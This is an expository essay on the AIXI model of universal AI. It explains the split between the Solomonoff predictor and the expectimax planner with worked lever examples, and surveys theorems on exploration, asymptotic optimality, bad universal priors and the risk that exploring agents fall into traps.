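# Separating prediction from planning in AIXI and other idealized agents

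## How AIXI combines a predictor with a planner

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from what happens, and collects as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting any sequence that follows a computable rule. Sequential decision theory covers how an agent that already has the right probabilities should choose actions whose consequences unfold over time. In AIXI, Solomonoff induction supplies those probabilities. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard for learning agents rather than a design for one.

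A single formula defines AIXI, and it has two separate parts. A *predictor* assigns probabilities to future observations, given the past and the actions under consideration. A *planner* takes those probabilities and a goal, compares the futures that different actions would lead to, and returns an action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls universal learning and stochastic planning the agent's "two key elements". *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which draws agent architectures as wiring diagrams, likewise gives AIXI one component that stores the universal predictor and another that uses the predictor and the history to choose an action.

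People who build learning systems often separate prediction from planning in a similar way. This separation suggests that an agent's generality comes from its predictor, and that the planner is an accessory one can attach, redirect or leave off. Whether these ideas are right depends on exactly what each part does.

### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. The record of all actions, observations and rewards so far is the *history*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this loop.

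AIXI receives its goal through a reward signal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) considers two other ways to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language, so it would work poorly even with a dog. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always maximizes reward, but flexible in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns reward. AIXI's predictor must therefore forecast rewards along with the agent's other inputs.

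A *policy* is a rule that maps the history to the next action. The rule can work in any way, and Legg and Hutter count even a program that prints the digits of √e or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The *value* of a policy in a given environment is the total reward it earns there on average.

Which agent has the higher total depends on the *horizon*, the number of cycles over which rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second is ahead by 936 to 900.

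*Discounting* sets the horizon gradually. It usually multiplies a reward $i$ cycles away by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 when it is a hundred cycles away, so the agent in effect looks about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any such limit for a universal agent because, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They drop discounting and admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The simplest version of AIXI instead has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Hutter (2003) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent with a horizon of one cycle would play very bad chess, even if its reward reflected the number of pieces on the board. The planner uses the horizon and discount, but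 the predictor does not.

### Solomonoff induction, step by step

Set actions aside for a moment. A predictor has seen a string of bits and has to give a probability for the next one.

The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program $p$ is a string of $\ell(p)$ bits. Running it prints a sequence, so every program is a hypothesis about where the data came from.

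Each program then gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam, who advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's weighting keeps all the theories that fit and favours the simple ones. Legg and Hutter illustrate this preference with a standard test question that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule $2k$ gives 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but it takes longer to write down.

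To predict, add up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the observed string $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk stands for any continuation. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, which is the share of the weight of all programs whose output starts with $x$ that belongs to those printing a 1 next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the data. A program that always prints the same thing assigns the data a probability of 1 or 0, so updating eliminates the programs that printed something else and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

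$\xi$ also covers random processes, because up to a constant factor it equals a mixture of all computable probability distributions, with each distribution $\nu$ weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A starting weighting of this kind, which gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, is called a *universal prior*.

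Solomonoff proved that this predictor's total expected error is finite if the data come from some computable distribution $\mu$, even though the predictor is not given $\mu$. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one, averaged over what $\mu$ might produce. Summed over the whole infinite sequence, these errors stay below $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant that depends on the choice of $U$. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is less than 350 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero, though the bound does not determine when the errors occur. The theorem requires only a *grain of truth*, meaning that the real process must be among the hypotheses with positive weight. For Solomonoff's predictor, any computable process meets this requirement.

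### Expectimax and the AIXI formula

Now put the actions back, and suppose for the moment that the agent has the true probabilities. The best way to act is to work backwards from the end. In the last cycle, $m$, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before that, the best action is the one with the highest expected sum of the immediate reward and whatever the best last action would then bring. Carried back to the present, the rule is

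$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the history and $V$ is zero once the lifetime is over. This procedure is *expectimax*, short for expectation and maximum. It builds a tree of possible futures in which two kinds of branching alternate. Where the agent moves, the procedure takes the best branch, and where the environment moves, it averages over the branches. Chess programs that assume the best reply from the opponent have the same structure, with a minimum in place of the average. The order matters. The agent chooses its second action after seeing the first observation, so expectimax compares plans of the form "do this, and then, depending on what turns up, do that", and not fixed lists of actions.

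AIXI is expectimax with the unknown $\mu$ replaced by a universal mixture. Hutter's one-line form from 2012, in slightly shortened notation, gives the action in cycle $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that models an environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
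- $Q$ is the set of programs that answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when the universal machine $U$ runs them.
- The last sum collects the weights of all programs in $Q$. The actions, observations and rewards before cycle $k$ are the real history. Those from cycle $k$ on are one imagined future, so each imagined future has its own $Q$.
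- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward in that imagined future.
- Each $\max$ takes the best action available at its point in the tree, and each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might return.
- $\arg\max$ means that the agent wants the action itself and not the reward that goes with it.

The last sum is the predictor, the bracket is the goal, and the alternating maxima and sums are the planner. The formula leaves out the division that would turn the weights into proper probabilities, but this doesn't change which action is chosen because the divisor is the same for every action.

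*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly, as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, which is the average of all the candidate environments weighted by their priors. This definition specifies the same agent without mentioning a planner. It determines which action follows each history, but not how to compute that action. The predictor and planner in the formula are parts of one way to write the policy, and a machine with the same behaviour need not contain them.

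### Why the predictor takes actions as input

Unlike Solomonoff's programs, which run without input, AIXI's programs read the agent's actions as they run, and each observation they print may depend only on the actions taken up to that point. AIXI's predictor therefore gives the probability of the next observation if the agent takes a particular action, but assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves.

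In the 2000 paper, Hutter called problems passive if the system's output does not influence the environment. He held that Solomonoff's method solves all such problems if computational limits are ignored. But he wrote that active systems, such as those that play games or search for the best of many options, "can not be reduced to induction systems".

A game from Legg and Hutter's paper is a good example of a passive problem. Someone tosses two coins, and the player wins by guessing the number of heads. The guess affects the payout but not the coins, so a player who can forecast the coins only needs to name the most likely number and gains nothing by looking further ahead. Hutter's example of an active problem is finding the lowest value of a function within a limited number of tries. Each try determines what the searcher learns next, and a searcher that picks whatever looks best at each step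 does badly because it never uses a try just to gather information.

Hutter found that AIXI does not reduce exactly to Solomonoff's predictor, even when the task is pure prediction and AIXI is rewarded for each correct guess. This is partly because its mixture is a distribution over the agent's inputs but not its outputs. He nevertheless argued that AIXI should predict about as well.

Solomonoff's convergence result carries over to the action-conditioned mixture, but only along the history that actually occurs. This *on-policy* guarantee concerns the actions an agent takes, but planning also needs *off-policy* predictions about actions the agent is only considering. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that accurate prediction on visited histories does not establish the value of unvisited actions.

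### An example with two levers

A toy case with two hypotheses instead of infinitely many can be worked by hand. An agent chooses between two levers. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.55. Lever R always gives a reward of 1 if hypothesis A is true and 0 if hypothesis B is true. The program for A is 3 bits long and the program for B is 2 bits long, so their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/4, which become 1/3 and 2/3 when scaled to add up to one.

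An agent that plans a single step compares 0.55 for L with 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 for R, and pulls L.

With two steps, starting with L is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, because pulling L reveals nothing about R and the second choice is the same as the first. Pulling R shows which hypothesis is true. If the reward is 1, the agent rules out hypothesis B and pulls R again, for a total of 2. If the reward is 0, the agent rules out hypothesis A and switches to L, for a total of 0.55. Starting with R is therefore worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.55 = 1.03 on average, so starting with L is still slightly better.

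With three steps, starting with L is worth 1.65 and starting with R is worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1.10 = 1.73, so the choice changes from L to R.

| Steps planned | Start with L | Start with R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | L |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.03 | L |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.73 | R |

The predictor is identical in all three rows, with the same hypotheses, weights and update rule. Only the depth of planning differs. The three-step planner tries R, even though R will probably give no reward, because it has enough cycles left to benefit from what it learns. This exploration follows from the calculation of expected reward and doesn't require a separate incentive to explore.

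The short-sighted planners also never recover. Suppose the agent replans two steps ahead in every cycle. It pulls L, learns nothing, and so faces the same comparison and pulls L again in the next cycle, and in every cycle after that. If A is true, it forgoes 0.45 per cycle, even though its predictor gave A a one-in-three chance from the start. The problem extends beyond this example. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for a related universal agent, planning any fixed number of steps ahead need not converge to planning with an infinite horizon.

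The planner's goal can be changed as easily as its depth. If the planner adds up $1 - r$ instead of $r$, smaller payouts score higher. L is now worth 0.45. R is worth 1 if B is true and 0 if A is true, or 0.67 on average, so even the one-step planner pulls R. The predictor is again unchanged, because it only forecasts payouts and the planner determines whether they count as good or bad.

### Model-based and model-free agents

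Practical reinforcement learning has a similar split between prediction and planning. A *world model* predicts how the environment responds to actions. *Model-based* methods learn a world model, or are given one, and use it to choose actions. *Model-free* methods learn directly which actions lead to high reward, without a world model. The choice was already familiar in 2003, when Hutter wrote that reinforcement learning algorithms learn the unknown environment "or directly its value".

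In the lever problem, a model-based agent stores the two hypotheses with their weights and runs expectimax over them. A model-free agent needs much less machinery. It keeps a running average of each lever's payouts and mostly pulls the lever with the higher average. But if the goal switches from large payouts to small ones, the model-based agent can reuse everything it has learned about the levers, while the model-free agent has learned only how good each lever is for the old goal. This causes no trouble in the lever problem, which is so simple that an average of 0.55 under the old goal converts directly to 0.45 under the new one. In an environment where payouts depend on long chains of actions, a table of the best actions for one goal may be of little use for finding the best actions for another.

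In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes two kinds of predictor that are both often called world models. Passive predictors learn how observations tend to follow one another, for instance from video, while action-conditioned predictors learn how the environment responds to what the agent does. AIXI's predictor is action-conditioned, which a planner needs in order to compare the outcomes of different actions.

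Zhu also shows how the categories overlap. An agent can search through its world model when it acts, as AIXI does. It can also use the model beforehand, as a simulator in which to train a policy, and then act from the policy alone. A policy is a kind of prediction about which action comes next, so one network can learn actions and consequences jointly. Even a policy learned without an explicit model may have to capture a good deal about the environment to work well, so an agent called "model-free" because of how it was built may still contain a model.

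Idealized agents also fall on both sides of the distinction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an idealized agent, comparable in scope to AIXI, that applies universal induction to returns (the sums of reward that follow an action) without predicting the observations in between.

### Two claims and two senses of generality

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose contributors include Hutter and Shane Legg, updates the theory and connects it to current AI systems. It states that most of the "heavy lifting" in AIXI could in principle move into the predictor. It also treats AIXI as a recipe for building a general agent, in which one trains an increasingly universal predictor and then adds explicit planning and decision-making on top. The report leaves open how closely today's agents follow this recipe and how far trained models learn to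 make decisions without an added planner.

This picture rests on two claims. The first is that an agent is general because its predictor is. The second is that the planner is an optional part that one can add to a general system, give new goals or leave out without rebuilding the rest. The second claim is true of AIXI's formula by construction, because removing the maxima and the rewards leaves an action-conditioned universal predictor. But that is a fact about notation, and it carries over to a trained neural network only if prediction and planning are also separable in the network.

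"Generality" in the first claim could mean either of two things. *Breadth of prediction* is the range of processes a system can learn to forecast, and *breadth of achievement* is the range of environments in which it can reach goals. Solomonoff's theorem is about breadth of prediction. The lever example shows that this does not guarantee breadth of achievement, since the same predictor led to good or bad results on the same goal, depending on how far ahead the planner looked. An agent can also succeed without predicting well. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It may be impossible to forecast, but every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

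When Legg and Hutter set out to define machine intelligence, they chose achievement. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version, the Legg-Hutter measure, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of the policy in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, and fails in nearly all others.

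The formula gives no credit for prediction alone. Legg and Hutter discuss an older definition of intelligence as knowledge and the capacity for it, and ask whether a library would then count as intelligent. They conclude that knowledge is "not by itself sufficient" and that the agent must also be able to use it. They allow that something without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

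Legg and Hutter also give a case in which looking further ahead raises the score. An agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward in every cycle, or spend one cycle climbing, which earns nothing, and then slide down for a much larger reward. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards chooses to climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that the second agent will in general score higher on their measure. This comparison isolates planning less well than the one with the levers, because the second agent also has to predict one reward further ahead.

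AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but that is not independent evidence in its favour. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, and both AIXI and the measure give more weight to simpler environments. That weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

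The measure depends only on the agent's policy, which matters for the first claim. Two agents that respond to every history in the same way get the same score, even if one runs expectimax over a world model and the other looks up its answers in an enormous table. The measure can establish that an agent is general in what it achieves, but not which part of the agent, if any, the generality comes from.

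## Theorems on whether universal prediction yields optimal action

AIXI does not always learn to act optimally in computable environments, even though its predictor has strong mathematical guarantees and its planner makes exact use of the predictions. Hutter had conjectured something close to optimality in all such environments, but the conjecture turned out to be false. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but its predictions about untried actions may remain inaccurate.

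Most of the theorems below concern a version of AIXI that discounts future rewards, each of which is between 0 and 1. They also use a rescaled value, where 1 means receiving the highest reward in every remaining cycle and 0 means receiving no reward in any of them.

### The positive results

If the source of the data is computable and deterministic, it produces one fixed infinite sequence $x$. Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error then implies that the predictor makes at most about $K(x)$ wrong guesses over the whole sequence, where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$.

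For agents, the counterpart is *on-policy convergence*. Let an agent follow some policy $\pi$ in the real environment $\mu$. At each point, the mixture $\xi$ implies an estimate of how much reward $\pi$ will bring from then on. With probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ cycles. In other words, the agent's estimate of its own prospects becomes correct. Hutter published a weaker form of this theorem in 2005, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved the form given here. The theorem requires a grain of truth and discount factors that add up to a finite number. The environment need not repeat itself or allow the agent to recover from mistakes.

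A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every other policy is too, including one that does nothing. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point in it. Another computable environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses A's action and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A there, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment.

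*Self-optimization* is a more substantial property. A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them, along every history, including those the policy itself would not produce. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing in a given class, then so is the agent that runs expectimax over a mixture of that class. One such class consists of environments with limited memory in which the agent can always return to where it was, provided that its planning horizon keeps growing. As the horizon grows, the reward lost during a test of fixed length becomes an ever smaller share of the reward still to come. The theorem does not apply to AIXI's own class, because no policy is self-optimizing in all computable environments.

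### Actions the agent never takes

On-policy convergence compares two estimates of the same policy's value, so it does not show whether that policy is the best one. Leike explains that an agent that underrates a better policy may never follow it, and so never learn how good it is.

In the two-lever example, lever R pays 1 under hypothesis A, which has a weight of 1/3, and nothing under hypothesis B, while lever L pays 0.55 under both. The agent that always looks two steps ahead pulls L forever and correctly predicts every payout it receives. If A is true, it earns 0.45 less in every cycle than it would by pulling R, and it never observes any evidence against its choice.

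An agent that looks three steps ahead avoids this problem, but only because A starts with a fairly large weight. If A's weight is $p$, trying R first is worthwhile only for an agent that looks more than $0.55(1-p)/(0.45p)$ steps ahead. This threshold is 2.4 steps when $p = 1/3$ and 1,221 steps when $p = 1/1000$.

In other cases no horizon is long enough to make the agent pull R. Suppose we replace B with a hypothesis C, under which the first pull of R permanently ends reward from both levers. Over $n$ steps, pulling L is worth $0.55n$ and pulling R is worth $n/3$, so with these weights L is better for every $n$. If A is true, the agent misses nearly half of the available reward because it gives weight to C, which is false.

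### Bayesian agents stop exploring

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in each of them, its value approaches the best value attainable from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish a strong form, in which the gap between these values goes to zero, from a weak form, in which only the gap's average over time does. A weakly optimal agent may therefore keep making serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

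Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. In Leike's version of the theorem, there is always some environment in which the agent's value eventually stays exactly 1/2 below the optimal value. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually judges that further exploration would lose more reward than it could be expected to gain, so it stops exploring and doesn't notice if the environment later changes.

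Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the first possibility and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

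At the very beginning, a single test of action 1 is worth making. The plan that includes it has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing. But suppose the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "never" is now 102/103. If that hypothesis is true, another test costs one unpaid step, which leaves a value of 0.45. If it is false, the value is at most 1. Another test is therefore worth at most

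$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than the 0.5 from continuing with action 0, and it remains less as long as the agent makes no further tests. So the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

Lattimore and Hutter extended Orseau's result beyond Bayesian agents. They proved that no agent with a computable discount function is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof starts with an environment where the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Long runs of "down" reduce the agent's value well below 1/2, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making them. A second environment is identical until that point, but afterward a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever.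 Because the agent never makes such a run, it can't distinguish the two environments, and its value in the second remains at least 1/4 below optimal.

Second, no computable agent is even weakly optimal. For any computable policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards only the other action. Third, under some discount functions, no agent is weakly optimal, whether computable or not. One example is a discount function that makes the agent's planning horizon grow in proportion to its age, because each worthwhile exploration then lasts a fixed fraction of that age.

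These proofs assume that the agent never randomizes, a restriction that Leike stresses and that later turned out to matter. Lattimore and Hutter also found a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The agent acts on the first hypothesis on its list that fits everything it has seen, but at step $n$ it has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of random actions about $\log n$ steps long. The bursts must keep getting longer because a short burst can miss a reward that appears only after a long run of the right actions.

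### Two priors that ruin AIXI

Orseau's theorem leaves open how badly AIXI can do. Leike and Hutter showed that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI can do almost as badly as any agent could. Such priors are still universal, because they give every computable environment a positive weight.

The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture puts most of its weight on this environment:

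$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components make identical forecasts. No observation can shift weight from one to the other, so their ratio stays at 1 to $\varepsilon$ forever. If the agent departs from $\pi$, the first component promises 0 and the second promises at most 1, so departing is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 < \varepsilon$$

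The value of following $\pi$ is its expected reward under $\xi$. If this exceeds $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. The construction generalizes hypothesis C in the lever example and works for any computable rule that yields a little reward.

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction, the task at which AIXI should be strongest. The agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows $\pi$ and averages 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would average 1/2. By on-policy convergence, its predictor still learns to forecast which of these guesses will fail. AIXI can therefore expect its next guess to earn nothing and still make it, because the mixture assigns a high probability to hell after the other guess. An agent with a horizon of one cycle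 avoids the problem because later rewards don't affect its choice.

The *indifference prior* makes AIXI's choices arbitrary when the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. The prior comes from a universal machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. With two possible actions, the machine swaps the agent's action in cycle $k$ if the $k$th bit of the mask is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. It then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. All masks are equally long, so they all have the same weight. For every program in which one action yields reward and the other doesn't, there is an equally weighted program with the two actions swapped. These differences cancel out when the planner averages over programs, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't break the tie, because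 each cycle has its own bit in the mask.

Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. The machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. They also note that such a machine is bad for prediction over a limited period. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule out an error at every one of the first $m$ steps.

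### Why the choice of machine matters more for an agent

A universal prior depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but for prediction the choice makes little difference in the long run. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a fixed translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to each program. The bound on a predictor's errors therefore grows by at most a constant.

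A short translator between universal machines gives an agent little protection, as the dogmatic prior shows. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs a translator of at most $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Switching to the dogmatic machine would therefore raise the bound on a predictor's mistakes over an infinite sequence by only about seven, but it might make an agent follow an arbitrary rule for the rest of its life.

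Prediction differs from action because an agent's prior affects which observations it receives. In pure prediction, the next observation arrives regardless of what the predictor believes, and hypotheses that forecast badly lose weight. But if a mistaken belief in an agent's prior keeps the agent from taking some action, it never sees the evidence that would correct the belief.

Finding a natural machine might be a way to rule out the bad ones. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to find a stable weighting of machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but no such weighting exists. Another option is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine, but then the set of allowed machines depends on which reference machine is chosen.

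The same problem affects the Legg-Hutter measure. Its weights come from a universal prior, so a policy's score is simply its value in the mixture, $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = V^\pi_\xi$. AIXI gets the top score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If they use different ones, Leike and Hutter prove the following:

- For any version of the measure, some AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.
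- For any AIXI whose choices are deterministic, some version of the measure gives it a score near 0 while other policies score near 1. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on an environment where the action this AIXI takes first leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some version of the measure puts it arbitrarily close to the top.

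"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This weakens the case for treating a high Legg-Hutter intelligence score as evidence of generality. The score still reflects performance across all computable environments, but it can depend almost entirely on how those environments are weighted, and the theory provides no neutral way to set the weights.

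### Agents that keep exploring

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more. Researchers have designed several agents that keep AIXI's Bayesian predictor but choose actions differently.

*Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random according to the current weights. The agent acts as if that environment were the real one for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward, and then draws again. In the lever example, each draw has a 1/3 chance of selecting A and sending the agent to R, so the chance that it still hasn't tried R after ten draws is under 2%. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the real environment. They also showed that the agent isn't strongly optimal,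 because it can keep following mistaken draws forever, though ever more rarely.

*BayesExp*, which Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, normally acts like AIXI, but when the information it could expect to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it spends an effective horizon gathering as much information as possible. The threshold falls towards zero over time. One pull of R yields 0.92 bits of information about the levers on average, and pulling L yields none, so BayesExp tries R when the threshold falls below 0.92 bits. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

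*Inq* works similarly, but explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from explorations of various lengths. According to Cohen and colleagues, it is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. The impossibility proof for strong optimality doesn't apply to Inq because it randomizes.

AIXI, Thompson sampling and BayesExp can all use the same hypotheses, weights and updating rule, yet AIXI fails to approach optimal behaviour in some computable environments, while the other two succeed in all of them. At least this kind of generality therefore depends on the agent's rule for choosing actions as well as on its predictor, and a universal predictor can't make up for the difference.

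However, more exploration can reduce total reward. Leike and colleagues describe a set of $n$ possible slot machines, each with $n+1$ arms. Arm 1 always pays slightly less than 1, one unknown arm pays 1, and the others pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling arm 1, while Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before it finds the best one. With 100 possible machines, 100 steps and an arm 1 that pays 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 in total compared with always pulling the best arm, and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

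### The danger of trying everything

Wasted pulls matter less than irreversible harm. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy *from its current position*. If the agent falls into a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave, the best policy from there does no better than the agent, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011. Leike and colleagues added that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain high rewards.

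Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that the real environment offers no way to secure close to the maximum reward forever, and prove the following about any strongly asymptotically optimal agent. For any computable policy, any number of steps, and any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent will follow that policy for that many steps, starting from that kind of situation, infinitely many times.

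The proof resembles Lattimore and Hutter's. If the agent has tried something only ten times, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. The agent has to try again to be optimal in that environment as well, and the same argument applies after every further try.

If the agent keeps encountering situations in which some course of action would destroy it with a probability of at least 1%, it will take that course again and again. Its chance of surviving $n$ such attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses access to any means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that access only by losing much of its ability to act. A slightly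 milder result holds for weakly optimal agents. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq face this outcome even without the assumption about maximum reward.

As an example, the paper mentions that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

One way to avoid the problem is to assume that the environment always lets an agent recover from its mistakes. Under that assumption and some conditions on discounting, Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average loss per step, relative to following the best policy from the start, goes to zero. The other way is to accept a much weaker guarantee than optimality. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human, and asks for help less and less often.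 In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, but it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### The defence of AIXI

Given these dangers, AIXI's reluctance to explore seems less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable behaviour. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Orseau's theorem is consistent with this. The agent that stopped testing action 1 put the odds at 102 to 1 against that action ever yielding reward, and given those odds it was right to stop. An agent that does better in the environment where action 1 yields reward from step 200 must do worse, on average, in the others.

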